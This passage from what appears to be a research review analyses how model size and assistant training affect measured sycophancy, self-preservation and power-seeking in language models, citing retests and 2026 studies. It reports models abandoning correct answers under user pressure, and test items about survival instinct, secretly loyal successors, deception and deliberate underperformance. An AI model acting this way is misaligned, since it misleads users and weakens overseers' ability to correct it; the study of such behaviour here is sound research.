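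With one run per size, the size coefficient β and the run term ρ cannot be estimated separately. Adding 0.5 to β and subtracting 0.5 × s from the run term at each size leaves every prediction unchanged. At 52B, for example, where s is about 0.9, size contributes 0.45 more and the run 0.45 less. If each run has its own slope, changes in those slopes can offset a change in the interaction δ in the same way.

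If researchers assume that the run terms are random, with an average of zero and no relation to size, they can test whether the scores follow a straight line across sizes more closely than random scatter would. A bend or a jump at a single size could still be either a real effect of size or an unusual run.

One reader estimated the 2022 base models' self-preservation scores at about 50% for the five smaller sizes and 60% for the two largest. If the scores had come in random order, the two highest would have belonged to the two largest models one time in 21. A straight-line test on the same round figures gives a p-value of about 0.04. This is modest evidence that size has an effect, provided the reader did not pick this chart because it looked striking. With dozens of question sets to choose from, several would show a pattern like this by chance.

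Interactions are harder to detect than average effects. With one run at each of two model sizes, the difference between RLHF's effects on the score has twice the standard error of their average, so estimating the interaction as precisely as the average takes four times as many runs. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury et al., 2026) fitted a similar statistical model to exam answers in many languages. Larger open-weight models were more accurate, and models did worse in the original languages than in English translation, but the interaction was too uncertain to provide reliable evidence that the language gap was narrower in larger models.

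### How percentages create and hide interactions

A percentage cannot go above 100, so a score that starts high has less room to rise. The choice of scale can therefore determine whether RLHF seems to affect large models differently from small ones.

| Case | Model | Before RLHF | After RLHF | Change in points | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal in log-odds | Small | 50% | 73% | 23 | 1.0 |
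| Equal in log-odds | Large | 88% | 95% | 7 | 1.0 |
| Equal in points | Small | 50% | 60% | 10 | 0.4 |
| Equal in points | Large | 85% | 95% | 10 | 1.2 |

In the upper half of the table, RLHF multiplied the odds by the same factor in both models, but its effect on the large model would look much weaker on a chart of percentages. In the lower half, the two lines on a percentage chart would be parallel despite a threefold difference in log-odds. The same distortion occurs near 0%. It matters most for the sycophancy questions, where the largest models of 2022 were already near the top of the scale before any RLHF.

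Some interactions between model size and RLHF do not depend on the scale used for the score. If RLHF raises the score at one size and lowers it at another, no order-preserving rescaling can make the two effects equal. The same is true if two models start at exactly the same score and end at different ones. Astral Codex Ten's interpretation of the 2022 charts, that larger models learn faster from their training, is therefore fairly safe for question sets on which all the base models scored close to 50%, but less safe where the base models already differed.

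Log-odds are not always the right scale either. Suppose that at every model size, RLHF raises the frequency of the matching answer from 60% to 80% on the questions a model can follow, and the model guesses on the rest. A small model that follows 20% of the questions goes from 52% to 56%, while a large model that follows 90% goes from 59% to 77%. The large model's change is greater in both percentage points and log-odds, and only factual control questions would reveal that RLHF had the same effect on both models where they understood the question.

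The matching rate also introduces distortion because it turns every probability into a yes or no. If the researcher has the two answer probabilities p and q, the joint model can instead use log(p/q) for each question. This log ratio has no ceiling and does not jump when p passes q.

### Spending a fixed budget

A developer who wants to know how much RLHF changes a score at one size can train more runs, score more checkpoints or write more questions. With R runs, C nearby checkpoints averaged from the end of each run, and Q thousand questions, the variance of the estimated change is roughly

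σ²(run) / R + σ²(checkpoint) / (R × C) + σ²(question) / Q.

More runs reduce both the run term and the checkpoint term. More checkpoints reduce only the checkpoint term, and more questions reduce only the question term. The table gives the standard error of the change for a small and a large amount of run-to-run variation, both within the range that studies of other scores have found. Checkpoint noise is set at 2.5 points and question error at 1 point for 1,000 shared questions.

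| Design | Standard error if runs vary by 1 point | Standard error if runs vary by 4 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 run, 1 checkpoint, 1,000 questions | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| 1 run, 1 checkpoint, 10,000 questions | 2.7 | 4.7 |
| 1 run, average of 6 checkpoints | 1.7 | 4.2 |
| 3 runs, average of 6 checkpoints each | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 6 runs, 1 checkpoint each | 1.5 | 2.2 |

Averaging nearby checkpoints is the best first step because it requires no extra training. The developer only has to save and score more copies of the weights. This removes much of the error if runs vary little, but hardly any if they vary by 4 points, in which case only more seeds help. A developer with one run cannot tell which case applies.

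Averaging works less well if neighbouring checkpoints have correlated errors. If every pair has a correlation of 0.5, averaging six checkpoints reduces noise only as much as averaging 1.7 independent ones. Heineman and colleagues point out that averaging checkpoints reduces only one of many sources of noise. They also found that a moving average that gives recent checkpoints more weight made partly trained models better predictors of the final ranking at almost every stage of training.

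The placement of the checkpoints also matters. With a combined error of 3.0 and six scores spread evenly over a run, detecting a trend requires a rise of 9.8 points, as calculated above. With three scores near the start and three near the end, it requires a difference of only 6.7 points between the two averages. But this design cannot detect a score that falls and then rises, which Shapira and colleagues' formula allows even without noise. A developer who expects a bend should include checkpoints from the middle of the run, despite the lower precision.

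Training models at more sizes helps show the shape of a trend, but it can make the estimate of the total effect less precise. Suppose that a developer can train 14 models to measure the total effect of size between 810M and 52B, and that runs at the same size have a standard deviation of 4 points. Training two models at each of seven sizes gives a standard error of about 3.3 points for a straight-line rise. Training seven at each end reduces this to 2.1, but would have missed the corrigibility dip at 13B. Training one model at each of 14 sizes would be about as precise as training two at each of seven, but without repeated runs at the same size to show how much results vary by chance.

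Repeating runs takes less compute with small models. If training compute is proportional to the number of parameters, one 52B run uses as much as 64 runs at 810M. Several seeds at the small sizes would give a good estimate of run-to-run variation there, and two or three at the largest size would show whether the variation is similar. Assuming that it is would be risky, since the only two failed runs in *PolyPythias* were at its largest size.

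The guide for students recommends at least ten seeds. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), which compares two kinds of game-playing agent on small grid-world maps, used 30. It fixed the rule for choosing seeds before any run began, which prevented stopping once the results looked favourable. It also scored each trained agent repeatedly on the same maps, so the effects of the training seed, the map and the evaluation itself could be separated. Thirty RLHF runs of a large language model would be far more expensive, but the same plan would work at the smaller model sizes.

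Even three seeds can be informative. *Phantom Gains* (2026) repeated a self-improvement method based on majority voting and scored every run on the same 175 problems. In one run, the model learned to solve 20 problems and lost the ability to solve 11. In another it gained 19 and lost 29, and in the third it gained 18 and lost 24. A researcher who had trained only the first model would have reported an improvement.

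Once the checkpoints are available, part of the remaining budget could go to testing different wordings of the questions. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) compared ways of using a fixed number of model calls on an exam benchmark. Sampling more questions reduced the error until there were no new ones left. Using the remaining calls on new wordings of the prompt reduced it further. Disposition sets of about a thousand questions also run out quickly, and the 2022 team tested only one prompt.

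### When a large, repeated effect is enough

Some simple readings of a chart can still be valid despite these objections. A grid with one run per size cannot isolate the effect of size, but it repeats the RLHF experiment at every size. If there are seven sizes and the score ends higher than it started in all seven runs, the probability that all seven would move in the same direction by chance, whether up or down, is 1 in 64. This holds even if each run drifts like a random walk, as long as the runs drift independently.

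The size of the changes adds to the evidence. Suppose RLHF raises the score by an average of 15 points over the seven sizes, and the rises have a standard deviation of 5 points. The average has a standard error of 5 / √7, or 1.9 points, so it is almost eight standard errors above zero. The researcher does not need separate estimates of checkpoint noise or run-to-run variation, because the spread between the seven rises already includes both. This result would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 100 question sets.

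Looking only at the order of the scores also discards evidence from the size of the steps within a single run. Suppose a score rises by 6, 3, 5, 7 and 4 points between six checkpoints. All five steps of a random walk would go in the same direction once in 16 cases. But an ordinary random walk would rarely take five steps of such similar size in the same direction, and a test on the average step gives a p-value of about 0.002. The run's seed could still have given it a steady drift of its own, which can be checked by comparing it with the runs at other sizes.

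A trend that repeats across model sizes could still come from something all the runs share. If they used the same preference model, an accidental quirk in it could push all seven scores the same way. The trend would be real for that preference model but might disappear with another trained on new comparisons. A growing tendency to choose A or answer "Yes" could also recur at every size without any change in the disposition.

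The argument also works only if the effect is large. One commenter estimated a change of less than five points for the 2022 sycophancy questions, which is at most about half of the rise needed to reach the 5% significance level in the six-checkpoint example.

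## Repeating the sycophancy test on other model families

Researchers have retested sycophancy more often than any other disposition in the 2022 paper. Their results show how far a pattern in Anthropic's models carries over to other developers' models. The earliest retests reused the paper's opinion questions, which have no correct answer. The 2026 studies mostly use factual questions and measure how often a model abandons a correct answer, so old and new results can differ even if the models behave alike.

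### OpenAI models from 2022 and 2023

Soon after the paper appeared, Nostalgebraist tested eight OpenAI models on the paper's questions about natural language processing research, using random samples of 200 to 400 questions. The score was the average probability a model gave to the answer that matched the user's stated opinion. The intervals run from the 5th to the 95th percentile of 1,000 bootstrap samples.

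| Model | Size | Training after pretraining | Agreement | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| curie | Small | None | 48% | 45–51% |
| davinci | Large | None | 49% | 47–52% |
| code-davinci-002 | Large | None | 57% | 55–60% |
| davinci-instruct-beta | Large | SFT | 53% | 51–55% |
| text-curie-001 | Small | FeedME | 46% | 42–50% |
| text-davinci-001 | Large | FeedME | 60% | 57–63% |
| text-davinci-002 | Large | FeedME | 95% | 93–96% |
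| text-davinci-003 | Large | PPO | 93% | 90–95% |

FeedME is OpenAI's name for a form of supervised fine-tuning, and PPO is a reinforcement learning (RL) algorithm often used for RLHF. The base models curie and davinci differ in size, but both scored within two points of 50%. The newer code-davinci-002 leaned slightly toward agreement. None of the three showed the strong preference that Perez and colleagues found in Anthropic's large base models.

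Extreme sycophancy in this family did not require RL. OpenAI trained text-davinci-003 with RL but text-davinci-002 without it, and the two scored about the same. The type of fine-tuning does not explain the high scores either, because text-davinci-001 has the same FeedME label as text-davinci-002 but scored 35 points lower. Nostalgebraist suspected that OpenAI used different human feedback data for the later models.

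In 2023 Nostalgebraist repeated the test with cleaner code and two newly released base models, babbage-002 and davinci-002. The base models again showed little or no sycophancy, and it did not increase with size. Ethan Perez asked whether the scoring rule could explain the difference from his results. Nostalgebraist had averaged probabilities, while the 2022 paper used a matching rate, which would exaggerate a slight but consistent lean toward the agreeing answer. Nostalgebraist rescored the models with the matching rate, and the results hardly changed.

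Another reader noticed that Anthropic's prompts started the assistant's reply with "I believe the best answer is" before the opening bracket, while Nostalgebraist's left the phrase out. Adding it raised davinci's score from 53.7% to 56.7% and lowered davinci-002's from 53.5% to 52.6%. These shifts are smaller than the gap between davinci's 49% in the first test and 53.7% in the second, and far too small to explain Anthropic's result.

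The training text is the most plausible remaining explanation. Perez and colleagues suggested that their base models had learned to agree from online discussions between people with similar views. Anthropic's text may have contained more of these discussions than OpenAI's, but neither company's training text is public.

A commenter with access to the base version of GPT-4 later reported 56.7% agreement on 1,000 questions. That is about four standard errors above 50%, so the lean toward agreement is probably real. But it is no stronger than the much older davinci's with Anthropic's wording, so this comparison gives no sign that the lean grows with scale.

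### PaLM and Flan-PaLM

At Google, Wei and colleagues did find that sycophancy rose with model size. They gave PaLM base models with 8 to 540 billion parameters 1,000 questions from each of the three 2022 sycophancy sets, which cover language research, philosophy and politics. Agreement with the user rose by 19.8% from the 8B model to the 62B model and by another 10.0% from 62B to 540B. They also tested Flan-PaLM, the same models after instruction tuning, which is SFT on tasks phrased as instructions. Instruction tuning without any RLHF increased agreement at every size, by an average of 26.0% for the 8B model.

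When the group removed the users' opinions from the prompts, the models had no preference for the answers that would have matched them, so the rise was a response to the user rather than a bias in the questions. Wei and colleagues suggest that the score rises with size because larger models may be better at working out which option matches the user's opinion. The tendency to agree could then stay constant while the score rises, as with the comprehension effect in the self-preservation scores.

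Instruction-tuned models also agreed with obvious falsehoods. All but the smallest Flan-PaLM model rejected sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446 nearly every time when the user gave no opinion, but all of them tended to accept such sums when a user claiming to be a mathematics professor endorsed them.

More SFT could reduce the sycophancy. Wei and colleagues wrote training examples in which the truth of a claim did not depend on the user's opinion of it, and trained each Flan-PaLM model on them for 1,000 steps. Agreement with the user on the opinion questions fell by between 4.7% and 10.0%. The larger models also stopped accepting the false sums, but the 8B model began accepting them every time.

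These results come from models from 2022 and 2023, and developers have since changed both their pretraining text and their assistant training. The 2022 pattern did not fully carry over to other model families. Agreement rose with size in the base models of two of the three developers, and some form of SFT was enough to increase it in both Google's and OpenAI's families.

### How firmly a model holds an answer

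A more recent study, *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) by Jiarui Yao and colleagues, starts from a problem with counting changed answers. A model changes its answer only if the user's claim outweighs its initial preference for that answer. A low count can therefore mean that the model gives the user's claim little weight or that it was very sure to begin with.

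The study measures these separately. Let p₀ be the model's probabilities for the answer letters without any claim, and p its probabilities after a claim that the answer is x. If a is the model's original answer, then

lead = log( p₀(a) / p₀(x) ),

push = lead − log( p(a) / p(x) ).

A lead of one logit means that a is about 2.7 times as probable as x. The answer can change to x only if the push is at least as large as the lead.

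Suppose a base model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.60 and a wrong answer 0.20, a lead of 1.1 logits. A claim that shifts the model 1.5 logits toward the wrong answer makes that answer more probable. After assistant training, the same model gives the two answers 0.97 and 0.01, a lead of 4.6 logits. The same shift now leaves the correct answer far ahead, so counting changed answers would make the trained model look less sycophantic, even though the claim moved it just as far.

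Yao and colleagues applied this to 13 checkpoints from five lineages, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

- OLMo-2: the base model and the checkpoints after SFT, after direct preference optimization (DPO) and at release.
- Tülu-3: the checkpoints after SFT, after DPO and at release, all trained from the Llama-3.1 base model.
- Llama-3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral: the base model and the released assistant.

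DPO trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate preference model. The OLMo and Tülu recipes end with RL that rewards answers a program can check. Neither stage is RLHF as the 2022 paper uses the term, so these lineages show the effects of different kinds of training, not of more RLHF steps.

On four sets of multiple-choice questions, assistant training made the typical lead of a model's answer two to twenty times larger, while accuracy usually changed by only a few points. The push from "I think the answer is B" did not shrink in the same way. When the claim came in the same prompt as the question, the trained models changed their answers less often than their base models, mainly because they were surer of their original answers.

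### Deference in base models

Every base model already showed deference to a claim in the prompt. Yao and colleagues used 40 wordings that named an option, which varied in confidence and attributed the claim to the user, a professor, a stranger or an unsigned note. They compared the order of the wordings, by size of push, between base models and their released descendants. Over ten main comparisons, such as whether a professor's statement had a larger push than a notoriously unreliable stranger's, the order was the same in 196 of 200 cases.

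Much of this effect comes from naming a letter rather than from deference to a person. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" endorses nothing, yet its effect was between half as large and as large as that of the professor's statement. The source had only a weak further effect in base models, where the professor's statement or the user's own opinion added about one logit and the unreliable stranger's statement added almost nothing. In the released versions of OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, the professor's and the user's opinions added two to four logits over a bare mention, but in the assistants trained from Llama-3.1 they added roughly as much as in the base model.

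### Giving way in conversation

Yao and colleagues also tested whether a model would keep an answer it had already given. After the first answer, the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", without giving a reason or an alternative. They sorted each model's correct answers into fifths by the size of the lead, so that they could compare models that were equally confident.

With answers grouped into fifths by firmness, the Llama-3.1 and Mistral base models gave up at most 20% of the answers in any fifth, and almost none in the firmest. The Qwen2.5 base model gave up more than 20% only in its two least firm fifths. Released assistants gave up more than half of the answers in their least firm fifth, and between 6% and 52% in their firmest. Every assistant-trained checkpoint whose base model could be measured gave up answers more often than that base model in every fifth.

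Sycophancy appeared as early as SFT, but later stages affected it differently across model families. In Tülu-3, the rate was highest at the SFT checkpoint and fell after DPO. In OLMo-2, it rose from SFT to DPO and again to the released model. OLMo-2's base model has no score because it stopped answering with a letter in the second turn.

Naming an alternative had a much stronger effect. When the user replied "I think the answer is B", assistant-trained models switched to B on 61–100% of the questions they had answered correctly, compared with 12–52% when the same sentence came before the question. OLMo-2 changed all of its firmest answers at every stage after pretraining. Qwen2.5's assistant was the exception, changing only about a quarter of them.

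For most of the models, these results fit the paper's conclusion that how often assistants give way is unrelated to how firm their answers are. The exception is the bare objection, to which every assistant-trained model gave way less often when its answer was firmer.

The evidence that base models lack this behaviour is weaker than the evidence that assistants have it. It comes from only three base models, and the Llama-3.1 base model switched about half of its answers at every level of firmness when the user named an alternative. A base model that keeps its original answer may just be continuing a pattern, since transcripts often repeat earlier answers. The conversation tests were also short and allowed no reasoning.

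### Model size in the newer studies

Yao and colleagues' main experiments cannot test the effect of model size, but a smaller control included Llama-3.1 at 70B and Qwen2.5 at 14B, 32B and 72B. Base models held their answers with leads of 2 to 5 logits at every size. In the plain prompt format, the lead was 3.5 logits for the 70B Llama base model and 5.0 for the 8B assistant, so assistant training had more effect on firmness than a nearly ninefold increase in parameters.

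The push did not shrink with model size either, although larger models gave the professor's opinion more weight relative to the user's. In the Qwen2.5 base models, the user's opinion had half a logit more push than the professor's at 7B and half a logit less at 72B. The control did not cover conversations, so it doesn't show whether larger models give way more often when a user objects.

*Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) tested size more thoroughly, with 56 open models of 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. Each question offered a correct answer and a plausible wrong one, in both orders, and eight kinds of prompt endorsed the wrong answer. Models changed 55% of their initially correct answers when an expert endorsed the wrong one, and 17% when the user endorsing it was "very unsure". They changed fewer than 1% when the prompt mentioned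 that the user was a professor but endorsed no answer.

Among chat-tuned models, larger ones changed their answers less often, with a rank correlation of −0.70 or stronger at every level of initial firmness. Base models showed no clear trend with size. Larger base models had larger leads, but the claims also moved some of their answers further, and these effects partly cancelled out in the number of changed answers.

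Chat tuning had different effects on small and large models. In 17 of 23 matched pairs, the chat-tuned version was more robust than the base model against the most damaging prompt. Five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer, and the sixth was Qwen3-14B. When chat tuning made a model below 7B less robust, the proportion of changed answers rose by a median of 42 percentage points. Over all pairs, chat tuning reduced changed answers from 23.3% to 16.3%. De Marez and colleagues resampled questions and found an interval of 5.2 to 8.9 points for this reduction. The reduction was no longer reliable when they treated each pair of models as one observation, because the direction of the effect varied with model size.

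The falling trend on facts is compatible with the rising trend in PaLM, because the same tendency to defer could produce opposite trends with size on factual and opinion questions. On an opinion question, a model may barely favor one answer over another, so even a slight push from the user decides the answer. Larger models would then agree more often if they match the user's opinion to an answer option more reliably. On a factual question, a larger model usually favors its answer more strongly and is therefore harder to sway. This explanation is an inference from separate studies, and Flan-PaLM's acceptance of absurd sums shows that a strong enough push can change even an answer the model strongly favors.

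### Conflicting results for base models

*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found almost no deference in most base models. It compared base and chat-tuned models from five families and counted the questions on which a misleading cue made a model switch from the correct answer to the one the cue suggested. Llama-3.1's base model switched on 11 questions and its chat-tuned model on about 5,950. In OLMo-2, the rate among questions that the model could answer rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after SFT. Yao and colleagues, by contrast, found that assistant training made changed answers rarer in single prompts. Four of the five families are the same in both studies, so the choice of models cannot explain the conflict.

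The cues explain part of it, because only one of the seven was a user's suggestion. The others included irrelevant facts, worked examples with wrong answers, and a false record of the model's own earlier answer. OLMo-2's assistant followed that false record about 99% of the time. An assistant could resist a user's suggestion and still be easily misled by the other cues.

The near-zero counts for base models may have another cause. Yao and colleagues ended every prompt with "Answer:", so that a letter was the natural next token. Gupta and colleagues asked for a single letter and then took the most probable next token among the letters A to P. A base model might predict a sentence there, and both "A" and "I" are common first words. It could then rank the same letter first with and without the cue, which would count as resistance. This is a conjecture, but one could test it by measuring the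 total probability that the base models gave to the listed options.

Gupta and colleagues' measurements of internal activity support a weak form of deference in base models. They trained a simple classifier on a base model's activations to predict which questions its chat-tuned version would get wrong because of a cue. Adding a user's suggestion to the questions raised the classifier's score by 0.17, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Five other cues raised it by an average of only 0.03. Base models therefore seem to register a user's suggestion, even where their answers did not change.

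Qwen2.5 was the exception in this study too, with about 5,580 changed answers in the base model and 3,680 in the assistant. Gupta and colleagues point out that its developers used earlier chat-tuned models to filter its pretraining text and write some of it. That could also be why Qwen2.5's base model gave in more readily than the other two when a user objected. Because its training text was partly written by an assistant, the base model is a poor substitute for the zero-step models of 2022.

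The conflict with *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) probably comes from a misreading. Yao and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters abandon about half of their correct answers when a user objects. The rates were 40.7% for Gemma-3-4B and 51.7% for Llama-3.2-3B, but "base" in the results table means a model without the intervention being tested. The paper does not specify which release of each model it used. Its sample replies open with phrases such as "You're right to question me!", which suggests chat-tuned versions. If so, the rates agree with what Yao and colleagues found in assistants.

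### Preference training in either direction

Studies of OLMo-3-7B seem to disagree about whether DPO increases or reduces sycophancy. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured how often the model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, averaged over 11 wordings of the objection. The rate rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after DPO. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, reported that sycophancy was suppressed mainly at the DPO stage.

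The second study measured how much adding a persona vector increases a model's sycophancy, rather than how sycophantic the model is without it. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activations, calculated from the difference between text that expresses a trait and text that suppresses it. Adding the vector while the model writes strengthens the trait. Moskvoretskii and colleagues could extract a working sycophancy vector from a very early stage of pretraining, and vectors from the base model still worked on the finished assistant.

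The vector can increase sycophancy by less after DPO even if the model has become more sycophantic. In a hypothetical case where the vector raises sycophancy from 20 to 70 points before DPO and from 35 to 70 afterwards, its effect drops from 50 points to 35 because the model starts out more sycophantic. The effect may also shrink because DPO has made the model harder to steer. In either case, a direction that exists early in pretraining shows that the model can represent sycophancy, but is little guide to how often it will give way to a user.

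Blank and colleagues also traced the rise to OLMo-3's preference pairs. In half of them, Qwen3-32B had written the preferred answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B the rejected one. Only 4% of the full dataset was multi-turn conversations, and the group found no example of an assistant abandoning a correct answer under pressure. However, Qwen3-32B itself gave way to pressure 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B.

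The mathematics of DPO suggests how the habit could transfer without examples. DPO treats the log of how much more probable an answer has become as its reward. If model C writes all the preferred answers and model R all the rejected ones, the reward that best fits the pairs is

r(y) = log( p_C(y) / p_R(y) ),

where p_C(y) and p_R(y) are the probabilities that each model would write answer y. Training then favours whatever C is more likely to write than R, including on subjects that the pairs never mention. Blank and colleagues approximated this for sycophancy by log(s_C / s_R), the log ratio of the two models' rates of giving way. Over 15 training runs with different pairs of models, it explained 76% of the variation in the new model's rate.

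The clearest test swapped the labels marking which model's answers were preferred. When training favoured Qwen3-32B's answers over Qwen3-0.6B's, OLMo-3's rate rose from 12% to 35%. Swapping the labels on the same answers lowered it to 0.6%, so the direction of the effect depended on whose answers the training favoured. Fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone produced less than half of the increase from DPO, so the contrast between the two models' answers mattered more than imitation.

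The Tülu-3 results confirm that the effect comes from the data rather than from DPO. Tülu-3's official preference pairs came from a varied pool of models, and its sycophancy rate fell slightly at the DPO stage, in line with Yao and colleagues' result. When Blank and colleagues rewrote the pairs with the two Qwen3 models and started from the same SFT checkpoint, the rate more than doubled.

Blank and colleagues compared ten released assistants and found that larger and more capable models often gave way more, whereas De Marez and colleagues found the reverse. Blank and colleagues objected after the model had answered, while De Marez and colleagues included a claim with the question. Yao and colleagues found that these two kinds of sycophancy are different behaviours. Blank and colleagues also used only questions that every model first answered correctly, so a lack of knowledge does not explain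 why the larger models gave way more.

If larger models do give way more often, building preference pairs this way would make an effect of size look like an effect of training. The preferred answers come from a large model and the rejected ones from a small model, so DPO pushes the new model toward whatever distinguishes the two, while its own size stays at 7 billion parameters. Sycophancy would then rise across that model's checkpoints during preference training, even though the tendency came from the difference in size between the two models that wrote the answers.

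## Self-preservation and power-seeking in base and chat-tuned pairs

Little published work tests whether open model families repeat the 2022 pattern for self-preservation and power-seeking. A pair (a base model and the chat-tuned model made from it) could answer part of this question, though less of it than the 2022 grid. The closest studies follow models through training other than RLHF, cover other subjects, or compare finished assistants.

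### What a pair can show

The two models in a pair have the same number of parameters and the same pretraining, so size cannot explain a difference between them. The difference is the combined effect of everything the developer did after pretraining, such as SFT, preference training and RL on mathematics or code. Comparing the two models cannot isolate the effect of RLHF steps, because RLHF is mixed with other training and the pair includes no intermediate checkpoints.

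SFT and RLHF can offset each other. If SFT lowers a survival score by 15 points and RLHF then raises it by 5, the chat-tuned model scores 10 points below its base model. A researcher who tests only those two models might wrongly conclude that RLHF reduced self-preservation. Researchers can largely avoid this problem by using families such as OLMo-2, whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage.

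Researchers also usually prompt the two models differently, giving the base model plain text but putting the chat-tuned model's questions in its chat template, the markers that separated turns during its training. Testing both models with both prompt formats separates the effect of the prompt from the effect of training. The survival scores below are invented.

| Weights | Plain text | Chat template |
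|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55% | 50% |
| Chat-tuned model | 48% | 40% |

The usual comparison gives the base model plain text and the chat-tuned model its template, and it shows a drop of 15 points. When both models get the same prompt, the drop is only 7 or 10 points.

Base and chat-tuned pairs at several sizes are more informative than a single pair. The base models show how the score changes with size before any assistant training, if the developer pretrained them on similar text. The differences within pairs show whether assistant training has more effect at some sizes. However, a developer may use a different training recipe at each size, and the scores alone would not distinguish the effect of the recipe from the effect of size.

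The difference between the two models in any single pair could still be due to chance. Taking the difference removes oddities that the chat-tuned model inherits from its base model, but not chance variation in the later training.

### No direct repetition

A limited search of research papers found no study that gave the 2022 self-preservation or power-seeking questions to both the base and chat-tuned models in an open pair from Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Gemma or OLMo, so there are no scores by size to report. Someone may have run this test and published it on a forum or blog, as Nostalgebraist did with his sycophancy retest, but the search did not cover those.

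*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) reports scores for the chat-tuned half of one pair, Llama 2 13B Chat. The test used human-written questions from the 2022 paper, with 50 per disposition. The model's average probability for the answer matching the disposition was 35% for survival instinct, 57% for corrigibility and 22% for coordination with other AIs. With so few questions, the 95% margin of error on the survival score could be as large as 13 points.

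The group used a Llama 2 base model only to find directions in its activations that correspond to each disposition. Adding these directions to the activations of the chat model also changed its answers. As with the persona vectors for sycophancy, this result does not show how often the base model would choose either answer.

Their results also depended on the system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation. An instruction to show survival instinct raised the survival score from 35% to 52%, and an instruction to show the opposite lowered it to 26%. A reader of the 2022 charts estimated the gap between small and large base models at about 10 points, which a difference in system prompts could hide or imitate.

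In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) used the 2022 questions on survival, power-seeking, corrigibility and three other dispositions to track models through further training. They trained four released assistants, two Qwen and two Llama models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, each on mathematics or programming. Their methods included SFT and RL that rewarded answers a program could check.

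SFT changed the group's 15 alignment measures by an average of 5.0 percentage points. Individual changes ranged from −26 to +18 points, with about as many increases as decreases. The largest were on the 2022 questions and on refusals of harmful requests. RL changed the measures by an average of 1.5 points. After RL, the data ruled out a change of more than 5 points in 47 of the 60 combinations of model and measure. Only three measures had clearly shifted, and none came from the 2022 questions.

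This is evidence that many RL updates toward a reward unrelated to shutdown need not change what a model says about shutdown. RLHF could have more effect, because its reward comes from comparisons of whole answers, including their tone and attitude. The reported changes are averages over the two subjects, so a rise after mathematics training could cancel a drop after programming training.

The RL runs also differed from ordinary SFT in including a KL penalty, which limits how far training moves a model. When Elcock and colleagues added a KL penalty to SFT in two of the models, the average change fell from 4.7 to 2.3 points at the strongest setting. Part of the difference between SFT and RL may therefore come from how far the models moved, rather than from the kind of training.

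Measurements of the models' activations suggest that the changes were more than noise in the questions. Checkpoints with lower power-seeking scores tended to have a larger separation between their activations for power-seeking and neutral answers, with a correlation of −0.95. The 95% interval of −0.98 to −0.88 is probably too narrow, since many of the checkpoints came from the same four starting models.

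### The same models before and after assistant training

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) come closest to a controlled comparison of pairs. They asked whether models behave badly partly because their training text describes AI systems that behave badly. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models with different amounts of text about AI, gave them all the same SFT and DPO, and tested them before and after those two steps.

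The test has 4,174 questions, which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from blog posts, podcast transcripts and textbook chapters on AI safety. Each describes a situation and offers an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, the model is designing its successor and must choose whether to make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly to the model's own. The misaligned actions often involve self-preservation or gaining resources, but the questions also cover deception, sycophancy and deliberate underperformance. The published rates combine all of these.

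Tice and colleagues asked every question in four formats and with the answer options in both orders. Prompts for the base models began with a statement that the model was an AI. The chat-tuned models received either no such statement or a system prompt such as "You are an AI assistant". The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action on the 2,671 questions drawn from articles.

| Pretraining text | Base model | Chat-tuned, AI assistant prompt | Chat-tuned, no system prompt |
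|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Most text about AI removed | 30.9% | 31.4% | 30.8% |
| Extra text about misaligned AI | 50.8% | 26.8% | 26.9% |
| Extra text about aligned AI | 9.2% | 12.4% | 13.2% |

For the model trained on ordinary web text, the measured effect of chat tuning depends on the prompt. Without a system prompt, the chat-tuned model scores about 10 points below its base model. With the AI assistant prompt, which is closer to what the base model received, the drop is 3.7 points. The standard error of that drop is about 2.6 points if the variation between prompt formats is independent in the two models, so the drop could easily be due to chance.

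The effect of assistant training also depends on the pretraining text. With the AI assistant prompt, the same SFT and DPO lowered the score by 24 points in one model and raised it by 3 in another. A single pair is therefore not enough to estimate the general effect of chat tuning.

In other versions, Tice and colleagues added the synthetic text only near the end of pretraining, or after removing most other text about AI. They took 11 versions through both stages. Across these versions, the correlation between base and chat-tuned scores with the AI assistant prompt is 0.93. What the models had learned about AI from text still affected their answers after assistant training, but only about half as much, with a 10-point difference between two base models shrinking on average to about 5 points.

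These results fit the idea that larger base models score higher because they have learned more from stories and articles about AI. Removing most of this text lowered the rate from 45% to 31%, so such text can raise the score at a fixed size. But the study tested only one model size, so it cannot show whether larger models absorb more of it. It also included no RLHF, so it is not evidence about RLHF steps.

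A preference for one option position could explain a small part of the 14-point difference. This preference was strongest in the model trained on ordinary text, and it would pull that model's score toward 50%. With most prompts, the base models chose the first option between 40% and 60% of the time. At 60%, the preference would determine about one answer in five and raise a true rate of 31% only to about 35%.

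Each version was trained only once, so chance in training is harder to rule out. The published error bars cover only the eight prompt variations. Each full run took about 20,000 GPU hours and cost an estimated $35,000. Tice and colleagues cite work on training stability across seeds, including *PolyPythias*, as some reassurance, although two runs in *PolyPythias* failed.

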